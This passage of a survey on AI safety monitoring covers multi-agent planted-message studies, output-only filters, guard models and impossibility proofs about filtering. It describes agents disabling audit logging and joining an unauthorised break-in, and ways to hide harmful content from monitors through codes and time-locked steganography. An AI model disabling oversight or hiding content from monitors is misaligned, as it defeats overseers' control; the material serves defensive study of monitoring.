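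| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a gain of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary can affect every later conversation that uses it. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. The work covers only self-harm and harm to others, though OpenAI may extend it to biology and cybersecurity.

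### Planted messages in conversations between agents

When AI agents work together, harm can be spread across agents as well as messages. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) cites an incident from July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Roughly 700 of them took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. The volume of messages made it hard to tell which agents had contributed what.

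To study such cases, Chidichimo generated 2,520 harmful conversations of 10, 30 or 50 messages about audits, backups, access and payments. Each contains one or more planted messages that support a forbidden action, such as turning off monitoring. Some conversations have one to three planted messages, any of which is enough on its own. In others, the agent must combine two or three facts. Chidichimo works for Artificial Societies, which funded the study. The results include no human judgements.

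Each harmful conversation is paired with a decoy in which mismatched names break the link between the facts. For example, one message sends the logs to Kestrel, while another concerns maintenance on Harrow. The facts in a decoy sound much like those in a harmful conversation, but together they don't provide a basis for the forbidden action. A monitor has to compare the names to tell the two conversations apart.

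OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, given the full transcript, identified exactly the planted messages in 2,516 of the 2,520 harmful conversations. It was told the action and asked which messages supported it, so it didn't have to judge whether anything was wrong. In a separate test, monitors received the policy, the task instructions and all the messages, with no suggestion that a violation had occurred, and estimated the probability that the messages would lead to the forbidden setting. The table counts an estimate of at least 50% as a flag.

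| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful conversations flagged | Decoys flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.98 | 95% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.93 | 66% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, refusals counted as flags | 0.59 | 77% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, refusals left out | 1.00 | 24% | 0% |

Astra missed a third of the harmful conversations, although it could identify the planted messages in nearly all of them when given the action. Its AUROC suggests that a lower threshold would have caught more. Within the harmful conversations, its scores predicted the agent's behaviour no better than chance, so its low estimates don't seem to come from correctly expecting the agent to hold back. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to assess 1,772 of the harmful conversations and 1,592 of the decoys.

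Chidichimo did not test a monitor that sees one message at a time, but the decoys imply a limit for such a monitor. When the mismatch is between two messages, neither message alone shows whether the names match, so the monitor is in the same position as with servers A and B. This applies to three of the seven arrangements of planted messages, or 1,080 of the 2,520 harmful conversations. In the other four, one message can contain all the support for the action, and a monitor that knows the policy might recognise it.

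Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the agent that made the decisions, took the forbidden action in 12% of reruns when it needed three facts together, in 43% when it needed two, and in at least 99% when any one of two or three interchangeable messages was enough. In another simulation, the agents wrote their own messages and broke an explicit rule by disabling audit logging in 503 of 2,400 decisions. Only 22% of the 485 violations that Chidichimo could analyse depended on a combination of messages. In the rest, one message was enough to sway the agent, though a monitor might not have found that message suspicious.

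Chidichimo worked out which messages mattered by removing some and measuring the agent's support for the action again. Let h(S) be that support when the agent sees the set of messages S, measured as the log-odds of the action and capped at both ends. For the full set M, the necessity and sufficiency of message i are

necessity = h(M) − h(M without i)

sufficiency = h(i alone) − h(no messages).

If two messages make the same point, either can be enough to cause a violation, so neither is necessary. In the 1,670 qualifying conversations, removing the most necessary message cut violations from 93% to 45%, and removing the group the method selected cut them to 6%. With three interchangeable messages, removing one left violations at 99%. Repetition is therefore a problem for filters that check messages one at a time, even when each message is recognisable. If a filter independently blocks each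 of three such messages with 90% probability, at least one gets through 27% of the time.

The final action may be much easier to judge than the messages that led to it. Because the rules required audit logging to stay on, an output-only monitor given those rules could flag a command to turn it off, whatever the agents had written beforehand. Chidichimo compared monitors that read the messages with and without the final action, but didn't test one on the action alone. When the number of flags equalled the number of violations, including the action raised precision from 72% to 98% for Astra and from 74% to 98% for Gemini.

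Warnings before the action were also sensitive to the threshold. Chidichimo set thresholds on neutral episodes and applied them to episodes in which the agents faced incentives or pressure. Gemini then caught 66% of the violations and Astra only 1%, although both had an AUROC of 0.96 over all the decisions. Astra's 1% is very uncertain, with a 95% interval that reaches 72%.

### What a longer view costs

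A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after each new message processes N(N + 1)/2 messages over a conversation of N equally long messages, while one that reads each message once processes N. For a conversation of 300 messages, the rereading monitor processes about 150 times as much text. Caching can avoid some of the repeated work. Chidichimo's method needs still more computation because it reruns the conversation with different messages removed. It processed about 12,000 tokens for a conversation of 10 messages and 1.07 million for one of 200.

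The method was also less effective in longer conversations. Its removals cut violations from 47% to 3% in conversations of 100 messages, but only to 21% in conversations of 200. When Astra chose what to remove, the violation rate was at most 3% even at 500 messages, though Chidichimo tested only nine harmful conversations of that length.

Monitoring across many messages also reduces users' privacy. An operator can delete a message as soon as a one-message monitor has scored it, but judging risk across days or weeks requires keeping some record of what the user said. OpenAI limits the loss of privacy by keeping its safety summaries for a limited time and using them only for serious safety concerns. Human review would expose more of what users say. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* cites a warning from the suicide prevention expert Shelby Rowe that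 human moderation would raise privacy concerns.

A monitor that reads more messages at once also reads more text that could sway its verdict, whether that text came from a user, another agent or a web page. Summaries give the monitor less to read, but they protect it only if the same text hasn't already misled the model that writes them.

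## Filters that read the answer alone and guard models that read the question too

The simplest way to stop a conversation from swaying a monitor is not to show it the conversation. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) built a filter in which a second language model reads a chatbot's reply, without the user's prompt, and classifies it as harmful or harmless.

### One question about the reply

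The software pastes each reply into a fixed template that asks whether the text contains harmful content and allows two answers, "Yes, this is harmful" and "No, this is not harmful". The filter can be a second copy of the model that wrote the reply. It needs one extra call per reply, but no training or examples. Phute and colleagues present simplicity and speed as its advantages over earlier defences, one of which made generation take four times as long. They give no separate reason for leaving out the prompt, although this also keeps a jailbreak's wording away from the filter.

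They tested the method on 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies from each of two chatbots, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They got the harmful replies by modifying prompts from AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions. Each model then filtered both sets of replies, with the template's question placed either before or after the reply.

| Filter | Replies from | Harmful replies flagged (question before / after) | Harmless replies flagged (question before / after) |
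|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 96% / 98% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 96% / 98% | 42% / 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% / 100% | 80% / 38% |

Both filters caught nearly all the harmful replies, but Llama 2 also flagged many harmless ones, including one about how to open a spreadsheet. Putting the question after the reply helped a lot. Even so, with a 9% false-alarm rate, nearly all flags on ordinary traffic would be wrong, because harmful replies are rare.

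Phute and colleagues conclude that the filter reduces the success rate of attacks to "virtually 0". Fifty harmful replies per chatbot are too few to support that conclusion, since one miss in 50 is compatible with a true miss rate of about 10%. The harmful replies were also easy to recognise. Llama 2's replies were not consistently harmful, so the researchers picked explicit ones by hand. The test included replies such as instructions for making explosives, which are recognisably harmful on their own, but none like "Yes, that is a good option", which is harmful only in response to certain questions. Both models are now several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

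### Guessing the question from the answer

A filter that receives only the reply can still try to infer what the user asked. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024) describes a way to do this with a second model. After the chatbot answers the user's prompt, the second model reads only the reply and writes a prompt that could plausibly have led to it. The system then gives this new prompt to the original chatbot. If the chatbot refuses it, the user receives a refusal instead of the first reply.

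Suppose a jailbreak hides a request for weapon instructions inside a long story. If it works, the reply contains the instructions. In backtranslation, a model guesses the request from the reply, and here it will probably guess a plain request for the instructions, without the story. The chatbot's training has prepared it to refuse that plain request, even though it failed to refuse the disguised one.

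*AutoDefense* (2024) also relies on the fact that an attacker can write the prompt but cannot directly edit the reply. Its input agent reformats the reply, a group of language-model agents judges it, and an output agent either passes it on or replaces it with a fixed refusal. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), which uses AutoDefense as a baseline, describes the group's work as intent analysis followed by response evaluation. In the original design, the agents judge the reply, so they have to infer the intent from it. The protection is partial because an attacker can still influence the reply through the prompt.

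Inferring the prompt cannot lower the error bound from the first section. B has no information about the conversation beyond the reply, so its guess adds no evidence about whether the reply was harmful:

P(H=1 | O, S′) = P(H=1 | O).

Any benefit from backtranslation must come from making better use of the reply. It replaces the task of judging a long answer with that of recognising a request that should be refused, which may be easier for a model.

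B cannot pick out the 30 harmful replies among the 1,000 from the first section, because all 1,000 are identical. It will tend to guess a harmless question, which the chatbot would answer. B can also make the opposite mistake and infer a request to write a threat from the translation of a threatening letter, in which case the user gets a refusal. The method also depends on the chatbot's own judgement, so the second check changes nothing if the chatbot would answer the harmful request when someone put it plainly.

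### What guard models read

Most guard models read the prompt as well as the reply, so they don't have to guess what was asked. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines the two usual tasks: prompt classification, p(Y | X), and response classification, p(Y | X, R), where X is the prompt, R is the reply and Y is the label. Despite the name, a guard model doing response classification is an exchange classifier, because its label depends on both the prompt and the reply.

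*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues) summarises how the main systems handle a question and its answer. BeaverTails, a 2023 dataset, labels question-answer pairs as harmful or not. Llama Guard classifies prompts and replies under a list of hazard categories. WildGuard judges separately whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. Qwen3Guard has two versions. "Gen" judges finished replies and adds a "controversial" class between safe and unsafe, while "Stream" scores a reply token by token as the chatbot writes it.

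The templates that Artificial Analysis published with its comparison show what guard models take as input. WildGuard's template has one slot for the user's message and one for the assistant's reply. NVIDIA's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard reads the conversation and rates the user's message and the agent's response separately. IBM's Granite Guardian can use more, since its instructions refer to conversations, documents and tools.

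Researchers who measure jailbreaks also judge the question and reply together, but they can give the judge the plain question, which they know because the attack started from it. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six evaluators, several of which judge the reply against the original harmful question. One of them, JailbreakRadar, counts a jailbreak as successful only if the reply adds substantive content, provides or offers the requested information, and stays relevant to the original question. Another, JADES, splits the question into weighted sub-questions and scores the sentences that answer each. An operator, by contrast, sees only what the user typed, which may be a disguised version of the question. Backtranslation is an attempt to recover the plain version.

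Even the question and answer together can omit facts that matter. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) found a gap between safety ratings made with and without knowledge of the user's circumstances. A diet plan, for example, may be safe for most people and dangerous for someone with an eating disorder who hasn't mentioned it. An exchange classifier would miss that harm, as would an output-only monitor, because the disorder appears in neither the question nor the answer.

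### How much the reply adds to the prompt

Mishra and colleagues measured how much seeing the reply helps a guard model. They took 6,000 prompts from public sources, including ordinary user requests, harmful instructions and prompt injections. Seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families answered every prompt, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged whether each reply complied with a malicious intent. The researchers dropped 56 prompt-reply pairs that had no clear verdict. Of the remaining 41,944, 1,535 (3.66%) were harmful. On a sample of 1,050 pairs, the automated judge agreed with two human annotators 95% and 93% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

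The prompts' own labels, malicious or benign, matched the verdicts on the replies in only 50.46% of pairs. Cohen's kappa was 0.06. About 53% of the prompts were malicious, so independent labels with the same totals would agree about 47.2% of the time:

κ = (0.505 − 0.472) / (1 − 0.472) ≈ 0.06.

The prompt can be informative despite this low figure. When 53% of prompts are malicious and under 4% of replies are harmful, the two labels can agree on at most about 51% of pairs. The reported agreement is close to that maximum, and it implies that about 97% of the harmful replies answered prompts labeled malicious. Blocking every such prompt would have stopped nearly all the harmful replies, but it would also have blocked about 14 safe replies for each harmful one.

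The definition of harm helps explain the 97%, because a reply counts as harmful only if it complies with a malicious intent, and innocent prompts rarely contain one. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* instead rated prompts and replies on a severity scale, and found that 23% of harmful replies followed prompts that scored zero. Of these 32 replies, 29 were at the lowest harmful level and none were at the highest.

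A prompt label also cannot predict which model will give a harmful reply. In Mishra and colleagues' data, 509 prompts drew a harmful reply from at least one of the seven models. Of these, 159 drew harmful replies from just one model, and only 18 drew them from all seven.

The researchers next trained five classifiers on the pairs and tested each with and without the reply. A classifier with random scores would have an AUPRC of about 0.036 on this test set.

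| Classifier | AUPRC, prompt alone | AUPRC, prompt and reply | Precision, prompt alone | Precision, prompt and reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 7% | 75% |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 48% | 60% |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 49% | 58% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 47% | 64% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 46% | 61% |

Llama Guard's rise from 0.052 on prompts alone to 0.885 with replies exaggerates the value of the reply. All five classifiers were trained on prompts with replies, and the researchers removed the replies only at test time. Llama Guard had evidently learned to rely on them. LAYA scored 0.510 on the same prompts without replies, so the prompts contain much more information than Llama Guard's score suggests, and a classifier trained on prompts alone might do better still. Comparing the best score without replies, 0.510, with the best score with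 them, 0.885, is a fairer guide, though the two scores come from different classifiers.

Without the extra training, Llama Guard 3 raised fewer false alarms but missed more unsafe pairs when it read the reply as well as the prompt. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about half of the safe pairs from the prompt alone and about 8% with the reply included. Its miss rate rose from 27% to 55%. Adding the reply to a guard's input therefore doesn't always reduce both kinds of error.

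Much of the benefit appeared early in the reply. After the first 30% of the tokens, the trained classifiers reached about 85–95% of their full-reply AUPRC, and Llama Guard was already at about 0.78, probably because the opening words often show whether the model is refusing or complying. A system could therefore stop many harmful replies before they are complete, although the user may already have seen part of the text. Mishra and colleagues did not run such a system from start to finish, and they warn that a reply with a harmless opening could turn harmful after an early check.

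All of these experiments leave out the reply and keep the prompt, so they measure how much the reply helps a monitor that already has the prompt. An operator considering an output-only monitor needs to know how much the prompt would help a monitor that already has the reply.

### How much the prompt adds to the reply

*Do-Not-Answer* (2023) includes that comparison. It put 939 risky questions to six chatbots and collected 5,634 replies. Three annotators labelled each reply as harmful or harmless and settled disagreements by discussion. They found 193 replies, or 3.4%, harmful.

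The researchers trained Longformer, a small language model that can read long texts, on replies from five of the chatbots and tested it on replies from the sixth. They did this with each chatbot as the test case, once with the question included and once with the reply alone. Including the question raised F1 by an average of 2.6 percentage points (standard deviation 4.9 across the six chatbots) and recall by an average of 4.6 points (standard deviation 8.0).

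Those averages give equal weight to harmful and harmless replies, so they don't show how many harmful replies the classifier caught. The counts below are reconstructed from the published percentages and the number of harmful replies per chatbot.

| Chatbot | Harmful replies | Caught from the reply alone | Caught from the question and reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2 | 85 | 51 | 57 |
| Vicuna | 52 | 35 | 38 |
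| GPT-4 | 23 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| ChatGPT | 14 | 10 | 13 |
| LLaMA-2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 193 | 126 | 137 |

Including the question reduced the share of harmful replies the classifier missed from about 35% to 29%, while false alarms stayed at about 1% of harmless replies. The largest gain in F1, 10 points for LLaMA-2, came from catching one more harmful reply. On Claude's replies, the classifier did worse when it could read the question. The results suggest that context helps modestly, but there were too few replies to rule out chance.

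Hiding the question lowered performance much more on DiaSafety, where average F1 fell from 84.0 to 70.6. Two differences between the datasets would produce this contrast. Sun and colleagues selected DiaSafety replies that looked safe on their own, whereas the *Do-Not-Answer* replies are ordinary chatbot responses. The *Do-Not-Answer* replies are also much longer, averaging 63 words for GPT-4 and 145 for LLaMA-2, and a long reply usually reveals its topic.

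The choice of questions also matters. Every question in *Do-Not-Answer* is risky, so knowing that a particular question is risky does little to help a classifier. The chatbot goes along with some questions and not others, which is often clear from the reply alone. Seeing the question would probably have helped more if the dataset had included harmless ones.

The researchers also used GPT-4 to judge question-reply pairs, but they ran the reply-only comparison on Longformer alone. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how well a much stronger monitor would perform without the question.

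### Safe replies to alarming questions

Reading the question can also cause errors. A guard may flag a refusal because the request was harmful, even though the operator wanted the model to refuse. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* notes that graders of replies may need calibration for refusals, safety advice and educational explanations, which can contain harmful-sounding words.

Liu and colleagues tested how much the prompt alone affects a guard model's classification of the reply. They took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, replaced every reply with a blank space, and had three versions of Llama Guard classify it. A blank reply can't contain harmful instructions, so the prompt should have made no difference.

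| Guard | Average probability of "safe" after a safe prompt | After an unsafe prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 62% | 29% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 63% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 63% | 16% |

After an unsafe prompt, Llama Guard 3 gave a blank reply an average 84% probability of being unsafe. When the prompt was blank too, the probability was about 1%. But blank replies are unusual inputs, and a guard model might classify real refusals more accurately.

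Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) used real replies instead in *Safety Reconstructed*. They created 250 pairs by attaching the same safe reply once to a safe prompt and once to an unsafe prompt, then measured how much more often each guard labeled the reply unsafe when the prompt was unsafe.

| Guard | Rise in "unsafe" verdicts, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 42.4 |
| WildGuard | 30.8 |
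| Llama Guard 3 | 20.8 |
| Granite Guardian | 14.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13.2 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 6.0 |
| NemoGuard | 0.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.0 |

These figures cover safe replies in general, so they are not false-alarm rates for refusals. Some of the rise may be correct, because a safe reply can become harmful when paired with a dangerous question. A test that counts every change of verdict as a mistake will favour guards that ignore the prompt, and an output-only monitor would get a perfect score because it never sees the prompt. ShieldGemma, which scored zero here, also did no better than chance on DiaSafety.

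Lek and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule:

p(label | prompt, reply) ∝ p(reply | prompt, label) × p(prompt | label) × p(label).

The middle factor on the right-hand side depends only on the prompt. Alarming prompts are more common among unsafe examples, so when the prompt is alarming, this factor pushes the verdict towards "unsafe" whatever the reply contains. If the reply is a clear refusal, the first factor should outweigh this effect, but a guard trained to produce only a final label can learn to rely on the prompt as a shortcut.

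LLaDA-Guard, the researchers' own system, is designed to score only the first factor when it judges a reply:

score = log p(reply | prompt, unsafe) − log p(reply | prompt, safe).

The guard still reads the prompt, but it chooses the label that better explains the reply. It estimates the reply's probability under each label by hiding some of the reply's words and measuring how well it can restore them. Its average F1 across six test sets was 84.9, almost the same as WildGuard's 84.8, so it was less sensitive to the prompt without being clearly less accurate. NemoGuard and ShieldGemma use separate templates for judging prompts and replies, which Lek and colleagues credit for their near-zero results. NemoGuard's average F1 was 83.2, so it wasn't stable merely because it flagged very little.

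Instructing the judge is an easier remedy. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) gives its judge, GPT-4o, both the query and the reply, but tells it to assess the reply by its content, "disregarding the harmful content present in the query". The instructions also count a reply as unsafe if it directly responds to an unsafe query. The judge therefore has to use the query to understand the reply without counting the query's harmfulness against the reply. Liu and colleagues' blank-reply test shows that guard models don't do this reliably.

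The harm from flagging a refusal depends on how the flag is used. If the system replaces the reply with a standard refusal, the user may hardly notice, but loses more if the original also gave a crisis line number or suggested a safe alternative. A researcher who uses the guard to count successful jailbreaks will overestimate how often the attacks work. An operator who suspends accounts after repeated flags may punish users whose requests the chatbot had already refused.

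Because WildGuard separately classifies whether a reply is a refusal, another remedy could be to let every refusal through. That rule would need care, because a reply can both refuse and comply. *Do-Not-Answer* reports that ChatGLM2, when asked for help finding a buyer for stolen goods, first said it could not assist and then listed places to look.

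## Two proofs about what an output filter cannot decide

Better training could remove many of the errors guard models make on ordinary replies, but two research groups have proved that some errors would remain however well a filter was trained. In one proof, the filter lacks a fact about the person reading the output. In the other, the output contains all the information the filter needs, but using it to decide would take too long.

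In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) start from the idea that encoding a text preserves its content. Instructions for tax fraud are just as useful in cipher to a reader who can decipher them. A code g turns each text into another text, and its inverse g⁻¹ recovers the original. Σⁿ is the set of all texts of at most n tokens, and P is the set of texts that the filter permits. The filter passes on any output in P and replaces any other output with a permitted text, such as a refusal.

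The theorem has two premises. The model can apply any reversible code to its answer when a user tells it to. And if a text x is forbidden, then g(x) is forbidden too for a reader who knows g⁻¹. The filter sees only the output and has no information about which codes the reader knows. Glukhov and colleagues prove that in this case

P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ.

The filter must permit nothing or everything.

### The proof with four texts

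Suppose a model can produce only four texts, A, B, C and D, and only D is harmful. The obvious filter permits A, B and C.

Suppose a code swaps A and D and leaves B and C alone. A model using this code writes A whenever its plain answer would have been D, and a reader who knows the code recovers D from A. For that reader, A is as harmful as D. Since the filter can't determine whether the reader knows the code, it must always forbid A. Codes that swap B or C with D rule out those texts in the same way, so the filter must forbid all four texts. It could permit all four only if none of them were harmful to begin with.

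The general proof uses the same step. If P contains some texts but not all, some code swaps a permitted text with a forbidden one. The permitted text could then be the forbidden one in disguise, so the filter should have forbidden it, which is a contradiction. (Glukhov and colleagues swap equal-sized groups of texts, but one text from each side is enough.) If P is empty, the filter also has no substitute to send, because a reader might have a code that turns even a polite refusal into D.

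How much the filter must forbid depends on which codes the reader might know. There are 24 reversible codes for four texts, including the one that changes nothing, but the proof doesn't require all of them.

| Codes the reader might know | Texts the filter must forbid | Texts it can permit |
|---|---|---|
| None | D | A, B, C |
| One code that swaps A with B and C with D | C, D | A, B |
| The codes that move every text one, two or three places around the circle A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | None |
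| All reversible codes | A, B, C, D | None |

The all-or-nothing result holds once the possible codes can turn a harmful text into any other text. With fewer codes, the filter has to block only some of the harmless texts.

### The premise that practical filters reject

Glukhov and colleagues accept that the premise about the model's ability may fail, because language models make mistakes when they follow exact rules. They expect it to hold more often for models that can run code. Writing in disguised form can also make a model's answers worse, as the next section explains.

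Another difficulty with "any code" is that N possible texts have N! reversible codes, too many for a prompt of limited length to specify an arbitrary one. A swap is easy to specify, but only for someone who already has the harmful text and so learns nothing from the model. Glukhov and colleagues note that a real adversary would therefore need a code that works without the adversary knowing the answer in advance. Most such codes turn readable prose into odd-looking text, which a filter could block, though with some false alarms.

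The theorem is also a worst-case result. The second premise concerns a reader who knows the code, but the proof applies it to a reader who only might know it. Suppose one copy in a million of a certain bread recipe is a harmful text in disguise. For every million copies, permitting the recipe causes one error and blocking it causes 999,999. An operator who wants few errors, which is the aim behind the average-case bound in the first section, will permit it. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) acknowledge the worst-case focus in *Position*, the conference version of the paper, and say it is unclear whether people working on AI safety want guarantees at all.

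The second premise doesn't hold for practical filters. They judge a text by what an ordinary reader would understand from it, so a bread recipe counts as harmless even if somebody has a code that gives it a harmful meaning. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to these filters, and they can permit some texts and forbid others. An accurate filter can keep readable harmful text from reaching users, but the operator still can't guarantee that no harmful information gets through.

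Losing that guarantee matters mainly when a user wants forbidden instructions and will work to get them, because a coded reply does harm only if its reader decodes it. It matters little for a chatbot that insults a user or encourages a suicidal one, because a reply can't insult or encourage a user who can't read it.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a follow-up theorem for policies that are fixed sets of forbidden texts. If a model can produce every finite text, an error-free filter exists exactly when some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. If outputs have a maximum length, the forbidden texts form a finite list, so an error-free filter always exists in principle, although there may be no general method for constructing it.

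Amer and colleagues explain that this does not contradict the all-or-nothing result, which also concerns texts of limited length, because the policies differ. Their policy is a fixed set of texts, while the policy in the all-or-nothing result depends on what the recipient can decode. In the four-text example, a filter that blocks only D enforces "forbid D" perfectly. It fails only if the policy also forbids every text that someone could turn back into D.

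An operator who wants a guarantee about information has two options. One is to permit only a short list of approved replies, which makes the model much less useful. Even then, the choice among m approved replies can convey up to log₂ m bits, so k replies can convey up to k log₂ m. The other is to limit the leak rather than prevent it entirely. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) defines a bound ε on the forbidden information that an adversary can expect to gain over k exchanges, and proposes a defence that meets the bound by randomising responses. An adversary's growing confidence in a permitted answer doesn't count as a leak. The bound holds for a stated set of prior beliefs, so it may not cover an adversary who starts out knowing something else.

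### Codes agreed inside and outside the conversation

Glukhov and colleagues point out that the all-or-nothing theorem doesn't cover monitors that read the user's messages as well as the output. The first premise is that the user tells the model which code to apply. If the user does this in the conversation under review, an exchange classifier receives both the instruction and the answer. It can then forbid A in a conversation that sets up the swap between A and D, and permit A everywhere else.

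If the model and the reader agreed on the code outside the conversation, the conversation looks the same whether A means A or D, so an exchange classifier has no advantage over an output-only monitor. An ordinary user would usually have to set up the code in an earlier conversation that the model can still draw on, and a monitor that also reads that conversation would see the agreement. Somebody who controls the model's training could build in a code that appears in no conversation.

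Even with the instruction, the monitor may not be able to work out what it does. A user can describe a code as a program, and no general method can predict the behaviour of every program. This result doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited, but Glukhov and colleagues note that checking what programs do is also hard in practice, as the long struggle to detect malware shows.

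### A lock that takes time to open

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that a much stronger filter also fails (Theorem 4). This filter reads both the prompt and the answer and can run for longer than the model that wrote the answer, and the model and the reader share no secret. The proof assumes that a certain kind of cryptographic puzzle is as hard as cryptographers believe.

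The puzzle is a time lock, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way to send messages into the future. The sender can make one quickly, but opening it takes a long, preset amount of computation, and using many computers at once hardly helps. The sender multiplies two secret prime numbers p and q to get n, picks a number r, and publishes n and r. The solution is

s = r^(2^t) mod n,

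where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. To find s, one starts with r, squares it, takes the remainder, and repeats this t times.

With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the successive remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. The sender, who knows that 77 = 7 × 11, can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ = 16. Anyone can factor 77, but real puzzles use primes so large that nobody knows a practical way to recover them from n. Decades of experience support the assumption that the puzzle is hard, but nobody has proved it.

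Ball and colleagues represent harm by an oracle H, a function that gives each output a score, with 0 for harmless. It stands for what the output eventually does in the world. Neither the model nor the filter can consult it, though both may have learned from examples of harmful and harmless outputs. The theorem says that for every model M whose outputs vary enough, there are another model M′ and another oracle H′ with these properties:

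- H′ rates the outputs of M′ as harmful, and almost always agrees with H about the outputs of M.
- No efficient filter can tell the outputs of M′ from those of M.
- M′ takes about as long to run as M.

The construction relies on a language model choosing its words partly at random. M′ replaces the random choices with a locked message that looks random to anyone who hasn't unlocked it. Its text therefore reads like M's, so blocking odd-looking text doesn't help. H′ recovers the choices, unlocks the message and scores the text by what the message contains.

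The filter's recall on M′ is almost equal to its false-alarm rate on M. A filter that flags 1% of M's harmless outputs will flag about 1% of the harmful outputs of M′.

This failure has a different cause from the one in the four-text example. H′ scores the output alone, so the monitor has all the information it needs but can't do the necessary computation. An ideal monitor with unlimited time would make no errors. Seeing the prompt wouldn't help the monitor, because the prompt doesn't contain the harmful message. In the formal version of the theorem, the message is built into M′ rather than given to it as a prompt in the usual sense.

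### Guarantees and average performance

The model M′ and the oracle H′ are both artificial. Ball and colleagues say the model in their companion theorem on prompt filters may behave in a "contrived" way, and Theorem 4 reuses that theorem's technique. They also design H′ to match M′. Theorem 4 proves that every efficient filter fails on some particular measure of harm, but not that this happens for a harm an operator cares about.

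The locked message can do damage only if someone opens it. The formal proof sets t to 2^λ, where λ controls how hard the puzzle is. With λ at 100, opening the lock would take about 10³⁰ squarings, which no reader could manage. A smaller t would let a reader open the message, as Ball and colleagues remark, but the theorem would then cover only filters that run for less than about t^ε steps, for some fixed ε between 0 and 1. A filter could also open the lock if it ran for as long as the reader does.

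In a later version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) therefore limit the result to filters with less computing power than whoever receives the output. They also conclude that developers must devote at least as many resources to safety as to capability. The theorem on output filters doesn't support that threshold, because a filter in it can use more computing power than the model and still fail.

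The theorem also doesn't imply that filters do badly on average. Suppose a filter catches 95% of ordinary harmful outputs with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and one harmful output in a thousand comes from a model like M′. The filter's overall recall falls from 95% to 94.9%. No test on ordinary traffic would reveal the difference, but an operator who doesn't trust the model can't rely on such a test.

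Amer and colleagues make a similar point about policies that no algorithm can decide. Every filter for such a policy errs on infinitely many texts, but those texts may almost never occur. For any fixed pattern of traffic, there is a filter that never passes a forbidden text and wrongly blocks a permitted one less than 1% of the time. It passes the permitted texts from a finite list that covers more than 99% of the traffic, and blocks everything else. However, no single algorithm can build such a filter from every finite list, because it would have to work out which texts on the list are permitted.

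However, a filter with a low average error can still allow large losses from deliberate misuse. Amer and colleagues calculate that the expected loss per use is at least the share of uses that are adversarial multiplied by the adversary's success rate and the loss from each success. If one use in 10,000 is adversarial, a fifth of those succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected loss is at least $20 per use, however accurate the filter is on all other uses.

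Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a list of forbidden actions if it sees every action before it happens and can stop it, even though no filter can read an arbitrary program and always predict whether it will take a forbidden action. Such a monitor could enforce the rule in Chidichimo's simulation that audit logging must stay on. But it faces the same difficulty as an output filter when an ordinary action is harmful only because of its content, as when an agent writes a file whose contents are dangerous.

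## Anthropic's move from an output-only classifier to one that reads the exchange

The all-or-nothing theorem doesn't apply when a user sets up a code inside the conversation and the monitor reads that conversation. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. They judged each reply without the prompt. A year later, the company reported replacing them with a classifier that reads the prompt and reply together, and it published results of attacks on both designs.

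### The 2025 design

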